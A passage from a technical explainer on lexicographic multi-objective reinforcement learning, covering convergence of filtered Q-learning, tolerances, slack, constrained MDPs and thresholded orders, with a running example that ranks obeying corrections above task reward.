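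From then on, table n + 1 learns by ordinary Q-learning in the smaller MDP. Its entries may be badly wrong at that point, because the filters may have been wrong until then, but Q-learning converges from any starting values. Formally, Skalse and colleagues bound the expected error of each new target:

```
largest expected error of a new target  ≤  γ · (largest error in the current table)  +  c_t
```

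The term c_t, which collects the mistakes due to wrong filters, tends to zero. Since γ is below 1, each round of updates shrinks the error on average. A standard result on noisy averaging then shows that the table converges, so the claim holds at stage n + 1. Once all the tables have converged and exploration has faded, the agent's choices are lexicographically optimal. The proof for double Q-learning is shorter because Skalse and colleagues apply its known convergence result directly to the smaller MDP.

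The theorem gives no bound on how long the filters take to become correct. Until they do, updates to a lower-priority objective's Q-table can use the wrong target, which suggests that learning might slow down sharply as the number of objectives grows. To test this, Skalse and colleagues generated random MDPs with 256 or 512 states, four actions and a varying number of rewards, and counted the runs until the average reward settled. The count grew less than proportionally with the number of rewards. But the average reward can also settle when the agent has learned the wrong policy, so the count may not measure how long the agent takes to learn the right one.

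### Why waiting must cost something

The third condition rules out a failure that is easy to overlook. Suppose objective 1 is to reach a goal, with a reward of 1 on arrival and no discounting. Objective 2 gives a reward of 1 for every step spent waiting, with a discount factor of 0.99. In the starting state, the agent can either go to the goal, which ends the run, or wait, which leaves it in the same state.

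Going has a Q-value of 1 on objective 1, and so does waiting, because the agent can still go on the next step. The filter therefore keeps both actions, and the agent waits because waiting scores 100 on objective 2 and going scores 0. The same comparison recurs at every step, so the agent waits forever. Its return on objective 1 is 0, the worst possible, even though each choice was optimal for that objective when it was made.

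The argument for the smaller MDP fails here because it depends on discounting to shrink whatever happens after step n. Without discounting, the entire value of 1 can remain in the future indefinitely. No lexicographically optimal policy exists in this case. An agent that waits with probability p at each step, and otherwise goes, reaches the goal with certainty for any p below 1. Its return on objective 2 is p / (1 − 0.99p), which is about 50 at p = 0.99 and 91 at p = 0.999. The return approaches 100 as p approaches 1, but at p = 1 the agent never reaches the goal.

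The learning itself can also go wrong. If the Q1 entry for waiting starts at 5, every update has the target 0 + 1 × 5 = 5, so more experience never corrects it.

Discounting objective 1 at 0.99 solves both problems. Waiting is then worth 0.99 and going is worth 1, so a tolerance below 0.01 eliminates waiting. Guaranteeing that the run ends also works. If each wait has a 1% chance of ending the run without success, waiting is again worth 0.99. If the run lasts at most ten steps and the state includes a clock, the agent can wait nine times and go at the tenth step, which is optimal on both objectives. For problems that are certain to end, Skalse and colleagues order the states by their distance from termination. Every action has at least some fixed probability of moving the agent closer to termination, and the proof uses this probability in place of the discount.

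Postponement is not a problem when the objective is to avoid something. Suppose the reward on objective 1 is −1 for a disaster, which ends the run, and 0 otherwise, again without discounting. If the agent takes only actions that pass the filter, V1*(s) equals the expected reward in the first n steps plus the expected best value from there on. That best value is at most zero, so the expected reward in the first n steps is at least V1*(s), and the agent cannot fall short of V1*(s) by postponing. Filtering with correct Q-values therefore works for "never cause a disaster", including the undiscounted first entry of the Safety First utility. The convergence theorem still applies only if the run is certain to end, so learning the correct Q-values remains a separate problem.

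### Continuous actions

The filter has to check every action, which is impossible when an action is a real number or a vector of joint positions. *LPPG-RL* criticizes the whole value-based approach for this. *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues, 2023) extends filtering to such problems by sampling actions instead of listing them.

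Their method builds on soft Q-learning, in which the agent earns a bonus for keeping its choices varied. The best policy then takes each action with probability proportional to exp(Q), so it spreads its choices over many good actions. This suits a priority order, because the lower objectives need several near-optimal actions to choose from. For each higher objective i, the method defines an "action indifference space", the set of actions whose Q-value is within a tolerance τi of the best. The combined Q-value for n objectives is:

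```
Q(s, a)  =  ln c1(s, a) + … + ln cn−1(s, a) + Qn(s, a)

ci(s, a) =  1 if a is in the indifference space of objective i, and 0 otherwise
```

The logarithm of 1 is 0 and the logarithm of 0 counts as minus infinity, so forbidden actions have probability zero and the allowed ones have probabilities proportional to exp(Qn). In the earlier example, the agent chooses x between 0 and 1, with a value of 1 − x² for obeying and 5 + 4x for the task. A tolerance of 0.01 allows x up to 0.1. The agent picks x = 0.1 only about 1.5 times as often as x = 0, because exp(0.4) is about 1.5. If the task reward were 100 times larger, about 98% of its choices would lie between 0.09 and 0.1. The scale of the lower objective therefore affects how strongly the agent pursues it, but forbidden actions have probability zero at any scale.

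Rietz and colleagues describe this as the first demonstration that lexicographic problems reduce to a single reward. This is consistent with the result that no fixed weight works in every environment, because their reward is the smaller MDP written in another notation: it contains minus infinity, and its indicators ci come from Q-values learned in the particular environment.

The agent first learns each objective separately. It can then combine the results immediately, or relearn the lower-priority objectives one at a time with the filters in place. Relearning can reuse stored experience after discarding the forbidden actions. Relearning matters when objectives conflict. If objective 1 rewards moving left, objective 2 moving right and objective 3 moving up, the separately learned indifference spaces of the first two may have no action in common. Relearning objective 2 inside the indifference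 space of objective 1 guarantees that some action remains for objective 3.

Rietz and colleagues tested the method on a simulated agent whose first objective was to avoid an obstacle shaped like an upside-down U and whose second was to reach an area at the top of the map. Without relearning, the agent never hit the obstacle but sometimes got stuck inside the U. As in the example of the two jobs, this happened because its Q-values for the second objective were learned as if it could drive straight through. After relearning, it drove out and around the obstacle and performed about as well as a path-planning program, even when it used only stored data.

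None of the five alternatives put collision avoidance first, and they reached the goal faster because they accepted collisions. They included two standard algorithms with a penalty for departing from the avoidance policy, and a version of the method that replaced the filter with a penalty of 100 for each violation. Rietz and colleagues built these alternatives themselves from general-purpose methods, so the result shows that simple adaptations fail, but it does not show how the method compares with other lexicographic algorithms.

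They also simulated a robot arm with a nine-dimensional action. Its first objective was to keep out of a block of space, and its second was to reach a target. The filtered agent went around the block, while an agent that added the two Q-functions went through it. That is unsurprising, since the bonus for reaching the target was 100 and the penalty for being in the block was 10 per step.

Rietz and colleagues prove that relearning converges to the optimal soft Q-values, but the theorem assumes a finite number of allowed actions, so it does not cover the continuous problems for which they designed the method. Their claim that the agent respects the priorities during learning applies only after the first stage. During that stage, the agent learns to avoid the obstacle by unrestricted trial and error, which includes hitting it.

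The designer must also set the tolerances by hand, on the scale of the Q-values, and Rietz and colleagues acknowledge that this scale can be hard to estimate with neural networks. In the example with x, multiplying the obedience reward by 100 shrinks the allowed range from 0.1 to 0.01, even though the priorities are the same. Rietz and colleagues suggest inspecting the Q-values in a few important states and choosing tolerances that exclude the undesired actions there. *LPPG-RL* adds that the method can fail when the objectives' Q-values differ in scale, and that it depends on a computationally intensive grid search over actions. The paper's experiments compare LPPG-RL with two policy-gradient methods, so they test neither criticism.

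## How much tolerance the guarantees need and what it costs

The size of the tolerance determines which actions pass the filter. Suppose the learned Q-values on objective 1 in the running example are 100.001 for A, 99.999 for B and 99.95 for C. With zero tolerance, only A passes, and the agent gives up 300 points of task return because of an estimation error of 0.002. With a tolerance of 0.01, only A and B pass, and the agent chooses B. With a tolerance of 0.1, C also passes. C has the highest task value, so the agent takes it at every step, and its return on objective 1 falls from 100 to 95.

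A tolerance exists to absorb errors in the estimates, and a designer with perfect estimates could set it to zero. Slack is a loss on a higher objective that the designer deliberately allows for the sake of the lower ones, and perfect estimates would not remove the reason for it. The two are easy to confuse, because an algorithm can implement both by subtracting a number from the best Q-value. (A fixed threshold, above which further gains on an objective no longer count, is a separate device, and Tercan and Prabhu identify a class of problems on which Q-learning with thresholds fails.)

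### How small the tolerance has to be

The fifth condition of Skalse and colleagues' convergence theorem limits the tolerance:

```
0  <  τ  <  the smallest |qi(s, a) − qi(s, a′)|
            over all objectives i, states s and pairs of different actions a, a′
```

Here qi is the correct Q-value on objective i. Read literally, the condition rules out the problems people use the algorithm for. If two actions tie exactly on some objective, as A and B do, the smallest difference is zero and no positive τ is below it. If no two actions tie on objective 1, exactly one action in each state is best on it, and the second objective never affects the choice. Skalse and colleagues discuss exact ties as an ordinary case in their appendix, so they must mean the smallest non-zero difference, which is the gap.

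In the running example, the gap on objective 1 is 0.05. The Q-values on objective 2 are 497, 500 and 504, so the gap there is 3. Any tolerance below 0.05 therefore meets the condition.

The condition is stricter than necessary. If a fourth action had a Q-value of 99.949 on objective 1, the smallest gap would be the 0.001 between it and C. But a tolerance of 0.01 would still remove both actions, because they are far enough below the best. The condition only needs to depend on the distance from the best remaining action to the nearest one that does not tie with it.

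A very small tolerance meets the condition but requires very accurate estimates. If g is the gap, the filter is certain to keep tied actions when every estimate is within τ/2 of its true value, and to remove worse actions when every estimate is within (g − τ)/2. Setting τ = g/2 allows the largest errors. In the example, this means a tolerance of 0.025 and errors below 0.0125, on values of about 100. At a tolerance of 0.001, the errors would have to be below 0.0005.

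The designer usually cannot calculate the gap before learning, because it depends on the transition probabilities. The gap can also be much smaller than the differences in reward. Suppose one action commits the agent to ignoring a single correction 500 steps later, which lowers its reward on objective 1 by 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, this lowers the action's Q-value by 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.0066. A tolerance of 0.01 would treat the action as tied with the best one, although it would exclude C, which loses 0.05 immediately.

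### Tolerances that adapt to the values

A single tolerance for all objectives also makes the algorithm sensitive to the units of the rewards, whereas a strict order is unaffected by them. If the designer divides every task reward by 1,000, the gap between A and B on objective 2 shrinks from 3 to 0.003. At a tolerance of 0.01, both actions pass the final filter, so the agent picks between them at random and loses 30% of the attainable task return.

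The general form of the algorithm avoids this by allowing the tolerance to vary with the objective, state, time step and current Q-values. Skalse and colleagues suggest setting it to a fixed proportion of the best Q-value when the scale of the rewards is unknown. Rescaling the rewards then doesn't change which actions pass the filter, but adding a constant to them can. At a proportion of 0.0003, the tolerance on objective 1 is 0.03, and C fails. If the designer adds 1 to every reward for obeying, all the Q-values rise by 100 and the tolerance becomes 0.06. The gap is still 0.05, so C passes. The proportional rule also works poorly when the best value is close to zero, as it is in safe states for an objective that gives −1 for a disaster and 0 otherwise. The tolerance is then so small that estimation errors determine the choice between equally safe actions.

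They also suggest storing the Q-values in a low-precision number format so that rounding creates the ties. In the 16-bit floating-point format, neighbouring values just below 100 are 0.0625 apart. The estimates 100.001 and 99.999 both become 100, and 99.95 becomes 99.9375, so the filter works correctly in this case. However, the rounding cutoffs are fixed, and two close estimates can fall on opposite sides of one. For example, 99.97 becomes 100 and 99.96 becomes 99.9375.

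### What the algorithm guarantees for any tolerance

Skalse and colleagues also prove a weaker result that does not require knowledge of the gap. If the other four conditions hold and the discount factor γ is below 1, then for any constant τ > 0 and a lexicographically optimal policy π*, the learned policy πt at time t satisfies:

```
J1(π*) − J1(πt)  ≤  τ / (1 − γ)  +  an error that tends to zero
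J2(π*) − J2(πt)  ≤  τ / (1 − γ)  +  an error that tends to zero
```

The result follows from a lemma about policies that are slightly wrong at every step:

```
Let π be a policy with Q-values qπ, and let π′ be a policy that satisfies, in every state s,

    qπ(s, π′(s))  ≥  max over a of qπ(s, a)  −  τ

Then  J(π′)  ≥  J(π)  −  τ / (1 − γ)
```

To prove the lemma, let πn be the policy that follows π′ for the first n steps and π from then on. The policies πn and πn+1 differ only in the action after the first n steps, where πn+1 follows π′ once more and πn already follows π. If the agent is then in state s, continuing with π is worth at most the largest qπ(s, a). Taking the action of π′ once, and then continuing with π, is worth at most τ less than that. The difference lies n steps ahead, so discounting reduces its effect on the return to at most γⁿτ:

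```
J(πn+1)  ≥  J(πn) − γⁿ τ

J(πn)    ≥  J(π) − τ · (1 + γ + … + γⁿ⁻¹)   ≥   J(π) − τ / (1 − γ)
```

Since the rewards are bounded and γ is below 1, J(πn) approaches J(π′) as n grows, which proves the lemma.

No smaller bound is possible. If a single state has two actions with rewards τ and 0, taking the worse action once loses τ, and taking it forever loses τ/(1 − γ). In the running example, C likewise loses 0.05 at each step, for a total of 0.05/0.01 = 5, while the bound at a tolerance of 0.1 is 10. An action with a reward of 0.9 for obeying would lose the full 10.

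The loss can be much larger with a discount factor closer to 1:

| | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|
| Best return on objective 1 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Cost of taking C once | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Cost of always taking C | 5 | 500 |
| Largest loss at a tolerance of 0.01 | 1 | 100 |
| Tolerance that limits the loss to 1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

With a tolerance of 0.01, the largest loss is 1% of the best return at both discount factors, but the estimates must be far more precise at the higher discount factor. Distinguishing C from B means detecting a difference of 0.05 between values near 100 in the first column (one part in 2,000) and near 10,000 in the second (one part in 200,000). If the relative errors of a learned critic stay roughly constant as its values grow, a longer horizon makes it harder to find a tolerance large enough to allow for the errors but small enough to exclude C.

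The formula does not apply to undiscounted problems. If every run ends, the loss is at most τ times the expected number of steps, by the same argument. A tolerance of 0.01 can then lower the return by 10 points over a run of 1,000 steps.

### Why the guarantee stops at the second objective

The bound for objective 1 follows directly from the lemma. In Q-learning, the tolerance does not affect the first table, which converges to the optimal Q-values. The agent eventually always chooses an action within τ of the best.

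Once the estimates are accurate enough, a positive tolerance admits every action that is truly best on objective 1, and possibly some others. The additional actions cannot lower the best attainable value on objective 2. The agent stays within τ of that value at each step, so its return on objective 2 can be at most τ/(1 − γ) below that of a lexicographically optimal policy. It can also be much higher, as in the running example, where a tolerance of 0.1 gives a J2 of 900 instead of 500.

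For the general form with variable tolerances, Skalse and colleagues only sketch a proof. They also require that, from some time onwards, the tolerance used in the updates never exceeds the one used to choose the next action. The sketch relies on the tolerance not affecting the first table, which is true for Q-learning but not for SARSA. At a tolerance of 0.1, a SARSA agent in the running example settles on C, and its objective 1 entries for A and B approach 1 + 0.99 × 95 = 95.05 instead of 100. Its loss of 5 is still within the bound, but the proof for SARSA needs an argument that the sketch lacks.

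There is no such bound for objective 3. Suppose that the running example has a third reward, which is 0 for A and B and −M for C. At a tolerance of 0.1, all three actions pass the first filter. The second filter keeps only C, because its Q-value of 900 is now 4 above B's. The agent then takes C forever:

| | J1 | J2 | J3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexicographically optimal (always B) | 100 | 500 | 0 |
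| Learned at a tolerance of 0.1 (always C) | 95 | 900 | −100M |

Both bounds hold, but J3 can be arbitrarily low because M can be arbitrarily large. The gain on objective 2 causes this by raising the threshold for the second filter, so B, which was best on objective 3, no longer passes. A smaller tolerance does not always help. If C's reward for obeying is 0.999, C still passes with a tolerance of 0.01, and the agent loses only 0.1 on objective 1 but the same 100M on objective 3.

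The result also does not guarantee that the policy converges. If the tolerance in the running example is exactly 0.05, small fluctuations in the estimates determine whether C passes, and the agent may switch between B and C indefinitely. Skalse and colleagues consider such oscillation unlikely.

### Letting the tolerance shrink

A designer who doesn't know the gap might start with a large tolerance and reduce it towards zero, so that it eventually falls below the gap, however small. But the tolerance must also stay above the difference between the estimates of tied actions, which also shrinks towards zero, though not necessarily at the same rate.

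Suppose the estimates for A and B on objective 1 differ by about 1/√n after n visits to each, a typical rate for averages of noisy observations. The table compares two tolerance schedules.

| Visits n | Difference between A and B | Tolerance 1/n | Passes | Tolerance 1/n^¼ | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | A or B | 0.1 | A, B, C |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.000001 | A or B | 0.032 | A, B |
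| 100,000,000 | 0.0001 | 0.00000001 | A or B | 0.01 | A, B |

With the fast schedule, the ratio of the difference to the tolerance grows with every visit. The filter almost always removes one of the tied actions, with noise determining which one, so the agent behaves as if it had no tolerance. The error also spreads to the other tables, because the update for objective 2 takes its maximum over too few actions. With the slow schedule, the filter always keeps both tied actions, but it takes 160,000 visits to exclude C, which the agent prefers until then.

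The designer therefore needs to know how fast the Q-values converge, and convergence can be slow. For example, if a state has a single action that always gives a reward of 1, the discount factor is 0.99, the starting estimate is 0 and the learning rate is 1/n on the nth visit, then each update multiplies the error by 1 − 0.01/n. These settings satisfy the conditions of the theorem, but the error starts at 100 and is still about 87 after a million updates. Such errors largely cancel when two actions lead to the same next state, as A and B do, but may not when the actions lead to different states.

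Skalse and colleagues say that convergence should be reliable in practice if the tolerance shrinks to zero very slowly, but they have not proved this. Their convergence theorem requires the tolerance to approach a positive limit below the gap. The general form of the weaker result does not explicitly require a positive limit. Read literally, it would guarantee no eventual loss on objective 2 however fast the tolerance tends to zero, and the fast schedule is a counterexample. They also conjecture that tying the tolerance to how fast the Q-values are changing could give a formal guarantee of convergence with high probability, but they did not pursue this because of the extra computation and theory involved.

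### Slack and lexicographic value iteration

Slack uses the same arithmetic as tolerance, but the designer starts with an acceptable total loss and works back to the margin at each step. Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib introduced this approach in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (2015). Their algorithm, lexicographic value iteration, is a planning method, so it needs the transition probabilities and rewards. It filters actions one objective at a time, as before, but keeps every action whose Q-value on objective i is within a margin ηi of the best. At each stage, it finds the Q-values by value iteration, which repeatedly replaces each state's value with the value of its best action until the values converge.

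If δi is the slack on objective i, the margin is ηi = (1 − γ)δi. By the same argument as the lemma, losses of up to ηi at every step add up to at most ηi/(1 − γ) = δi. So from every starting state, the final policy's return on each objective i is within δi of the best value the algorithm found for that objective.

Wray and colleagues also let the order of the objectives depend on the state. In their test problem, a car can drive itself on roads with a speed limit of at least 30 miles per hour. While the driver is attentive, the algorithm puts travel time first, with a slack of 10 seconds. The driver becomes tired with probability 0.1 after each intersection, and the algorithm then puts fatigue from manual driving first. On a map of central Boston, the policy's route was direct for an attentive driver and longer, with more automated driving, for a tired one. Across ten city maps, the algorithm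 took 1.1 to 4.4 times as long as value iteration on a weighted sum of the objectives.

No fixed set of weights can reproduce every policy of this type. Wray and colleagues construct an example with four states in which two states require weights of exactly 1/3 and 2/3, and the other two require the reverse. The drawback of state-dependent orders is that the values in one region depend on choices made in another under a different order. The convergence proof assumes that the region with the largest error settles first and then stays fixed. This assumption is unnecessary if every state has the same order.

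Designers have also used slack to improve safety when it ranks below the task. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein rank an agent's assigned task first and avoiding negative side effects second, with slack on the task. The agent learns a penalty for side effects from feedback, and the method reduced side effects in three test domains. The norm-following agent in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* also filters with a margin, which the paper calls δ-lexicographic selection.

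### Why the safe margin wastes slack

The rule η = (1 − γ)δ assumes the worst case, in which the agent uses the full margin at every step. Most agents would not, so much of the slack goes unused. In the running example, a slack of 2 on objective 1 gives a margin of 0.02, which excludes C in every state, so the agent takes B and uses none of its slack. In the driving example, if the discount factor were 0.99, a slack of 10 seconds would let each choice add only 0.1 seconds. The algorithm would reject a single 8-second detour, although the whole trip would stay within the slack.

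Wray and colleagues point out that designers can relax the rule in practice, but then the guarantee no longer holds. If the margin in the running example were the whole slack of 2, C would be allowed at every step and the agent would lose 5. In other environments, the same margin could lead to a loss of up to 200. No margin makes good use of the slack of 2 in the running example, because any margin below 0.05 excludes C entirely and any larger one allows it at every step.

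Leaving slack unused can reduce the return by an arbitrarily large amount. If the task reward for C were 9 million instead of 9, the agent would still choose B under the safe rule and give up a return of hundreds of millions. Miura, Wray and Zilberstein (2022), in *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs*, credit Luis Pineda, Wray and Zilberstein with showing in 2015 that policies based on a margin in each state can be arbitrarily worse than the best policy that respects the slack. They conclude that these methods restrict the available actions too much.

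### Slack turns the problem into a constrained MDP

Alternatively, the designer can apply the slack to the whole return instead of to each action. The designer first finds the best return on objective 1, which is 100, and then looks for the policy with the highest J2 among those with J1 of at least 98. This is the constrained MDP from the introduction, in which the agent takes C 40% of the time. The table compares this approach with the safe margin.

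| Slack on objective 1 | Safe margin in each state (J1, J2) | Constraint on the whole return (J1, J2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (100, 500) | (100, 500) |
| 2 | (100, 500) | (98, 660) |
| 4.9 | (100, 500) | (95.1, 892) |
| 5 | (95, 900) | (95, 900) |

With the constraint, each point of slack raises task return by 80 points, up to a slack of 5. The smallest sufficient weight on objective 1 in the single-reward reduction is also 80, because both numbers equal the task return the agent gains per point of obedience it loses by choosing C.

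Miura and colleagues describe a general procedure, due to Pineda, Wray and Zilberstein, that turns a lexicographic problem with slack into a series of constrained ones:

```
for i = 1, …, m:
    find the policy with the highest Ji, subject to Jj ≥ Lj for every j < i
    Li  ←  (the Ji of that policy)  −  δi
return the last policy
```

Each limit comes from the best value found at the previous stage, so the designer doesn't have to guess it in advance. The limits can always be met, because the policy from one stage satisfies the constraints of the next. With zero slack, the result is lexicographically optimal, but no policy exceeds the limits, and some methods need one that does. Skalse and colleagues' policy-gradient algorithm therefore loosens each constraint by a tolerance that decays to zero.

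Each stage is a linear program, which is the problem of maximising a linear formula subject to linear constraints. The variables measure how often the agent takes each action in each state. For the running example with a slack of 2, let xA, xB and xC be the expected discounted number of times that the agent takes each action:

```
maximise     2 xA + 5 xB + 9 xC
subject to   xA + xB + 0.95 xC  ≥  98
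             xA + xB + xC  =  100,   and no variable is negative
```

The solution is xA = 0, xB = 60 and xC = 40, which gives a task return of 660. Dividing each variable by their total, 100, gives the action probabilities.

### How optimal policies change under a constraint

As in other constrained MDPs, the best stationary policy under slack on the whole return may have to randomise, and it can depend on where the agent starts. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) presents the standard definition of a constrained MDP, which fixes a distribution over starting states and allows policies that randomise and use the whole history. In the running example, a policy can use the history instead of randomising. An agent that takes C for the first 50 steps and B afterwards has returns of about (98.03, 658), almost as good as the best randomising policy. A constraint on the expected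 return treats this agent much like one that occasionally takes C throughout, or one that tosses a biased coin at the start and then takes C forever with a probability of 0.4. A designer might strongly prefer some of these three patterns of ignoring corrections to others, but the constraint does not express those preferences.

The starting distribution also affects what the agent should do in each state. Suppose that there are two separate copies of the running example, and the agent stays forever in the one where it starts. In copy 1, C pays 9 for the task, as before, and in copy 2 it pays only 6. The constraint requires an average J1 of at least 98. The agent should first use its slack in copy 1, where each point buys more task return. The probability of taking C in each copy then depends on how often the agent starts there:

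| Probability of starting in copy 1 | Probability of C in copy 1 | Probability of C in copy 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1/3 |

An agent in copy 2 therefore behaves differently depending on how likely it was to start in copy 1, although it can never go there. The per-state margin avoids this because it limits the loss from each starting state separately. An agent that starts in copy 1 also loses 4 in the first row and 5 in the second, both more than the slack of 2. The constraint allows this because the average across both copies is still 98.

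Deterministic, stationary policies are easier to predict, but Miura and colleagues note that finding the best one is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. Randomised policies are easier to compute because linear programs can be solved efficiently, though a program that covers every state can still be very large. On 5-by-5 search-and-rescue problems with about 89 million states, the full linear program solved no instances within an hour and 2 GB of memory. Miura and colleagues' algorithm examines only the states that good policies are likely to reach. It typically generated a few thousand states and solved most of the instances.

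Miura and colleagues also compared their constrained policies with those from lexicographic value iteration in search and rescue, simulated racing and route planning for a hybrid car. As they increased the slack in search and rescue, the returns from value iteration jumped suddenly, while the constrained policies gave a smoother trade-off between objectives. On one racetrack, value iteration failed to trade any return on the first objective for gains on the others, but its results on the lower-priority objectives were not very different from those of the constrained policies.

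Slack on the first objective can hurt the third even when the problem is solved exactly. Miura and colleagues note that more slack on objective 1 can raise the best value of objective 2, which tightens the constraint under which objective 3 is optimized. In the running example, a slack of 2 on objective 1 raises the best J2 from 500 to 660. With no slack on objective 2, the agent must then take C 40% of the time to reach 660. If C has a third reward of −M, J3 falls from 0 to −40M. A slack of 160 on objective 2 would allow the agent to return to B.

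## Fixed thresholds and why they break Q-learning

Slack is measured from the best value the agent could reach, whereas a threshold is a fixed number. In Tercan and Prabhu's example, a traveller with slack wants to take at most 20% longer than the fastest possible route, while a traveller with a threshold wants to arrive within 30 minutes. A threshold is easier to state because it doesn't require working out the fastest route first, but it may be impossible to meet. It can also make the right action depend on how much reward the agent has already collected, which a Q-table does not record.

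### Comparing returns up to a target

Thresholded lexicographic order gives every objective except the last a threshold, written T here, and ignores any return above it:

```
clipped return on objective i  =  min(Ji, Ti)    for every objective except the last
clipped return on the last     =  Jm

Policy π ranks above π′ if π has the larger clipped return
on the first objective where their clipped returns differ.
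```

In the running example, a threshold of 95 on obeying corrections makes A, B and C tie, and C wins on task return. A threshold of 98 excludes "always C", and the best stationary policy takes C 40% of the time, as in the constrained MDP. If no policy can reach the threshold, as at 101, the constrained MDP has no solution, but the thresholded order still ranks all the policies and puts B first, as the strict order does.

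### The 1998 learning rule

Gábor and colleagues built the threshold into the Q-table. Li and Czarnecki (2018), in *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write the rule out in full:

```
allowed(s, 0)  =  all actions
allowed(s, i)  =  the actions in allowed(s, i − 1) with the highest Qi(s, a)

Qi(s, a)  ←  min( Ti ,  ri + γi · Σ over s′ of P(s′ | s, a) · best(s′) )

best(s′)  =  max of Qi(s′, a′) over a′ in allowed(s′, i − 1)
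```

Here P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of landing in s′. A learning agent uses sampled next states instead of this probability. If every threshold is infinite, the algorithm is the zero-tolerance one described earlier. A finite threshold produces exact ties, because every action that reaches it gets the same entry, Ti. Small errors in values above the threshold therefore no longer determine the choice between A and B.

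According to *gTLO* (Dornheim, 2022), Peter Vamplew and colleagues changed this in 2011. Their version independently learns an ordinary Q-table for each objective and clips the values only when the agent chooses an action. The table compares the two versions in the running example at a threshold of 98, with a fourth action, D, that ignores every correction.

| Action | Reward for obeying | Entry if the update clips | Ordinary Q-value |
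|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 1 | 98 | 100 |
| C | 0.95 | 97.97 | 99.95 |
| D | 0 | 97.02 | 99 |

If the update clips, only A and B pass. If the agent clips only when choosing, all four actions pass, because 99 is above 98. If D has the highest task reward, the agent takes it at every step and gets a J1 of 0. Each Q-value assumes that the agent will obey perfectly from the next step on, but it never does. Li and Czarnecki warn that policies chosen by clipping the true Q-values can be arbitrarily bad, even when another policy meets the threshold from every state.

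Clipping inside the update is more cautious. An entry is never larger than the reward plus the discounted best entry of the next state. If the tables are accurate and the discount factor is below 1, applying this bound at every step of a run shows that the agent's return on objective 1 is at least its entry in the starting state, so an entry of 98 guarantees a return of at least 98. However, the agent may earn less task reward than the target would have allowed.

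### When the right action depends on the past

Q-learning relies on the Bellman equation, which sets the value of an action equal to its reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. This works only if the best action in a state does not depend on how the agent got there.

Suppose objective 1 counts safety checks, ten checks are enough, and there is no discounting. The agent first does either a full inspection (10 checks, no task reward) or a short one (6 checks, task reward 3). Both lead to the same state, where the agent either does four more checks or earns a task reward of 5 by building.

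| First step | Second step | Checks | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full inspection | More checks | 14 | 0 |
| Full inspection | Build | 10 | 5 |
| Short inspection | More checks | 10 | 3 |
| Short inspection | Build | 6 | 8 |

The best plan is to inspect fully and then build. In the second state, the agent should build if it has 10 checks and do more checks if it has 6.

The Q-table has one row for that state, with objective 1 values of 4 for more checks and 0 for building. Neither reaches 10, so only the higher one passes, and the agent does more checks whatever it did before. At the first step, the full inspection is then worth min(10, 10 + 4) = 10 and the short one min(10, 6 + 4) = 10. They tie, so the agent chooses the short inspection, which has the higher task value (3 versus 0). It meets the target but gets 3 points of task reward instead of 5.

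No other threshold leads to the best plan. At zero or below, every action meets the threshold and the agent stops at 6 checks. Thresholds between 0 and 10 produce the same behavior as 10. Above 10, the agent does all 14 checks. This happens because the clipped total can't be computed from the value of the second step alone. Doing 4 more checks adds nothing to the clipped total if the agent has already done 10, but determines whether it meets the target if it has done only 6.

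Here the agent could still follow the best plan by always building in the second state. But if the inspection is picked at random, with equal probabilities, no rule that looks only at the current state is right. An agent that remembers its total can finish with exactly 10 checks every time and earn an average task reward of 4.

An agent that does the reverse, building after 6 checks and adding four after 10, finishes with 6 or 14 checks. It also averages 10 checks and a task reward of 4, so the two agents tie when ordered by expected returns. Dornheim notes that clipping an average generally gives a different result from averaging clipped totals. Here, the clipped totals average 10 for the first agent and 8 for the second. A designer who needs ten checks on every run should therefore average the clipped totals.

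### Adding the running total to the state

The standard fix is to add the running total to the state. The second state above then becomes two states, "6 checks so far" and "10 checks so far", each with its own row in the table.

Tercan and Prabhu work this out for a driver who crosses the country with a toll budget. An employer pays the tolls, so the driver has no reason to spend less than the budget. The new state consists of the current city and the money left. The reward is zero until the journey ends, when it is the pleasure of the destination if the driver kept to the budget, and otherwise a penalty proportional to the overspend. Ordinary algorithms and their convergence proofs then apply.

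Tercan and Prabhu prove that this single reward orders any two journeys as the thresholded order does. The proof compares individual journeys, so it doesn't cover random outcomes. Suppose one route stays within budget and leads to a city worth 5, while another leads to a city worth 6 but has a 1% chance of overspending by a dollar. The second route is worth 0.99 × 6 minus 1% of the penalty, so the agent avoids it only if the penalty exceeds 94 per dollar. The required penalty grows as the chance of overspending shrinks, so this reward has the same weakness as fixed weights.

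The reward can also be hard to learn from. Until the agent has learned to stay within the budget, every completed journey gives a negative reward and an unfinished one gives zero, so the agent may learn not to finish.

The table also grows, since a budget of 100 whole dollars turns each city into at least 101 states, and two such budgets turn it into more than 10,000. With several thresholds, the designer must find out which of them the agent can meet together. Tercan and Prabhu suggest adding the thresholds one at a time in order of priority, or using binary search, but they concede that it is very hard to tell an impossible combination from one that takes a long time to learn.

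The same remedy works for other quantities that don't add up step by step. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max–Sum Costs*, Zhang, Muhammetkulyyev and colleagues (2025) plan routes to a goal, first minimizing the largest cost of any single step and then the total cost. The Bellman equation fails here too. Suppose the present step costs 3 and the largest later cost is 0 or 6 with equal probability. The largest cost overall is then 3 or 6, which averages 4.5, but taking the larger of 3 and the average of the largest later cost gives only 3.

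Zhang and colleagues add the highest cost so far, λ, to the state:

```
J(s, λ)  =  λ                                           if s is the goal
J(s, λ)  =  min over a of Σ over s′ of P(s′ | s, a) · J(s′, max(λ, cost of this step))
```

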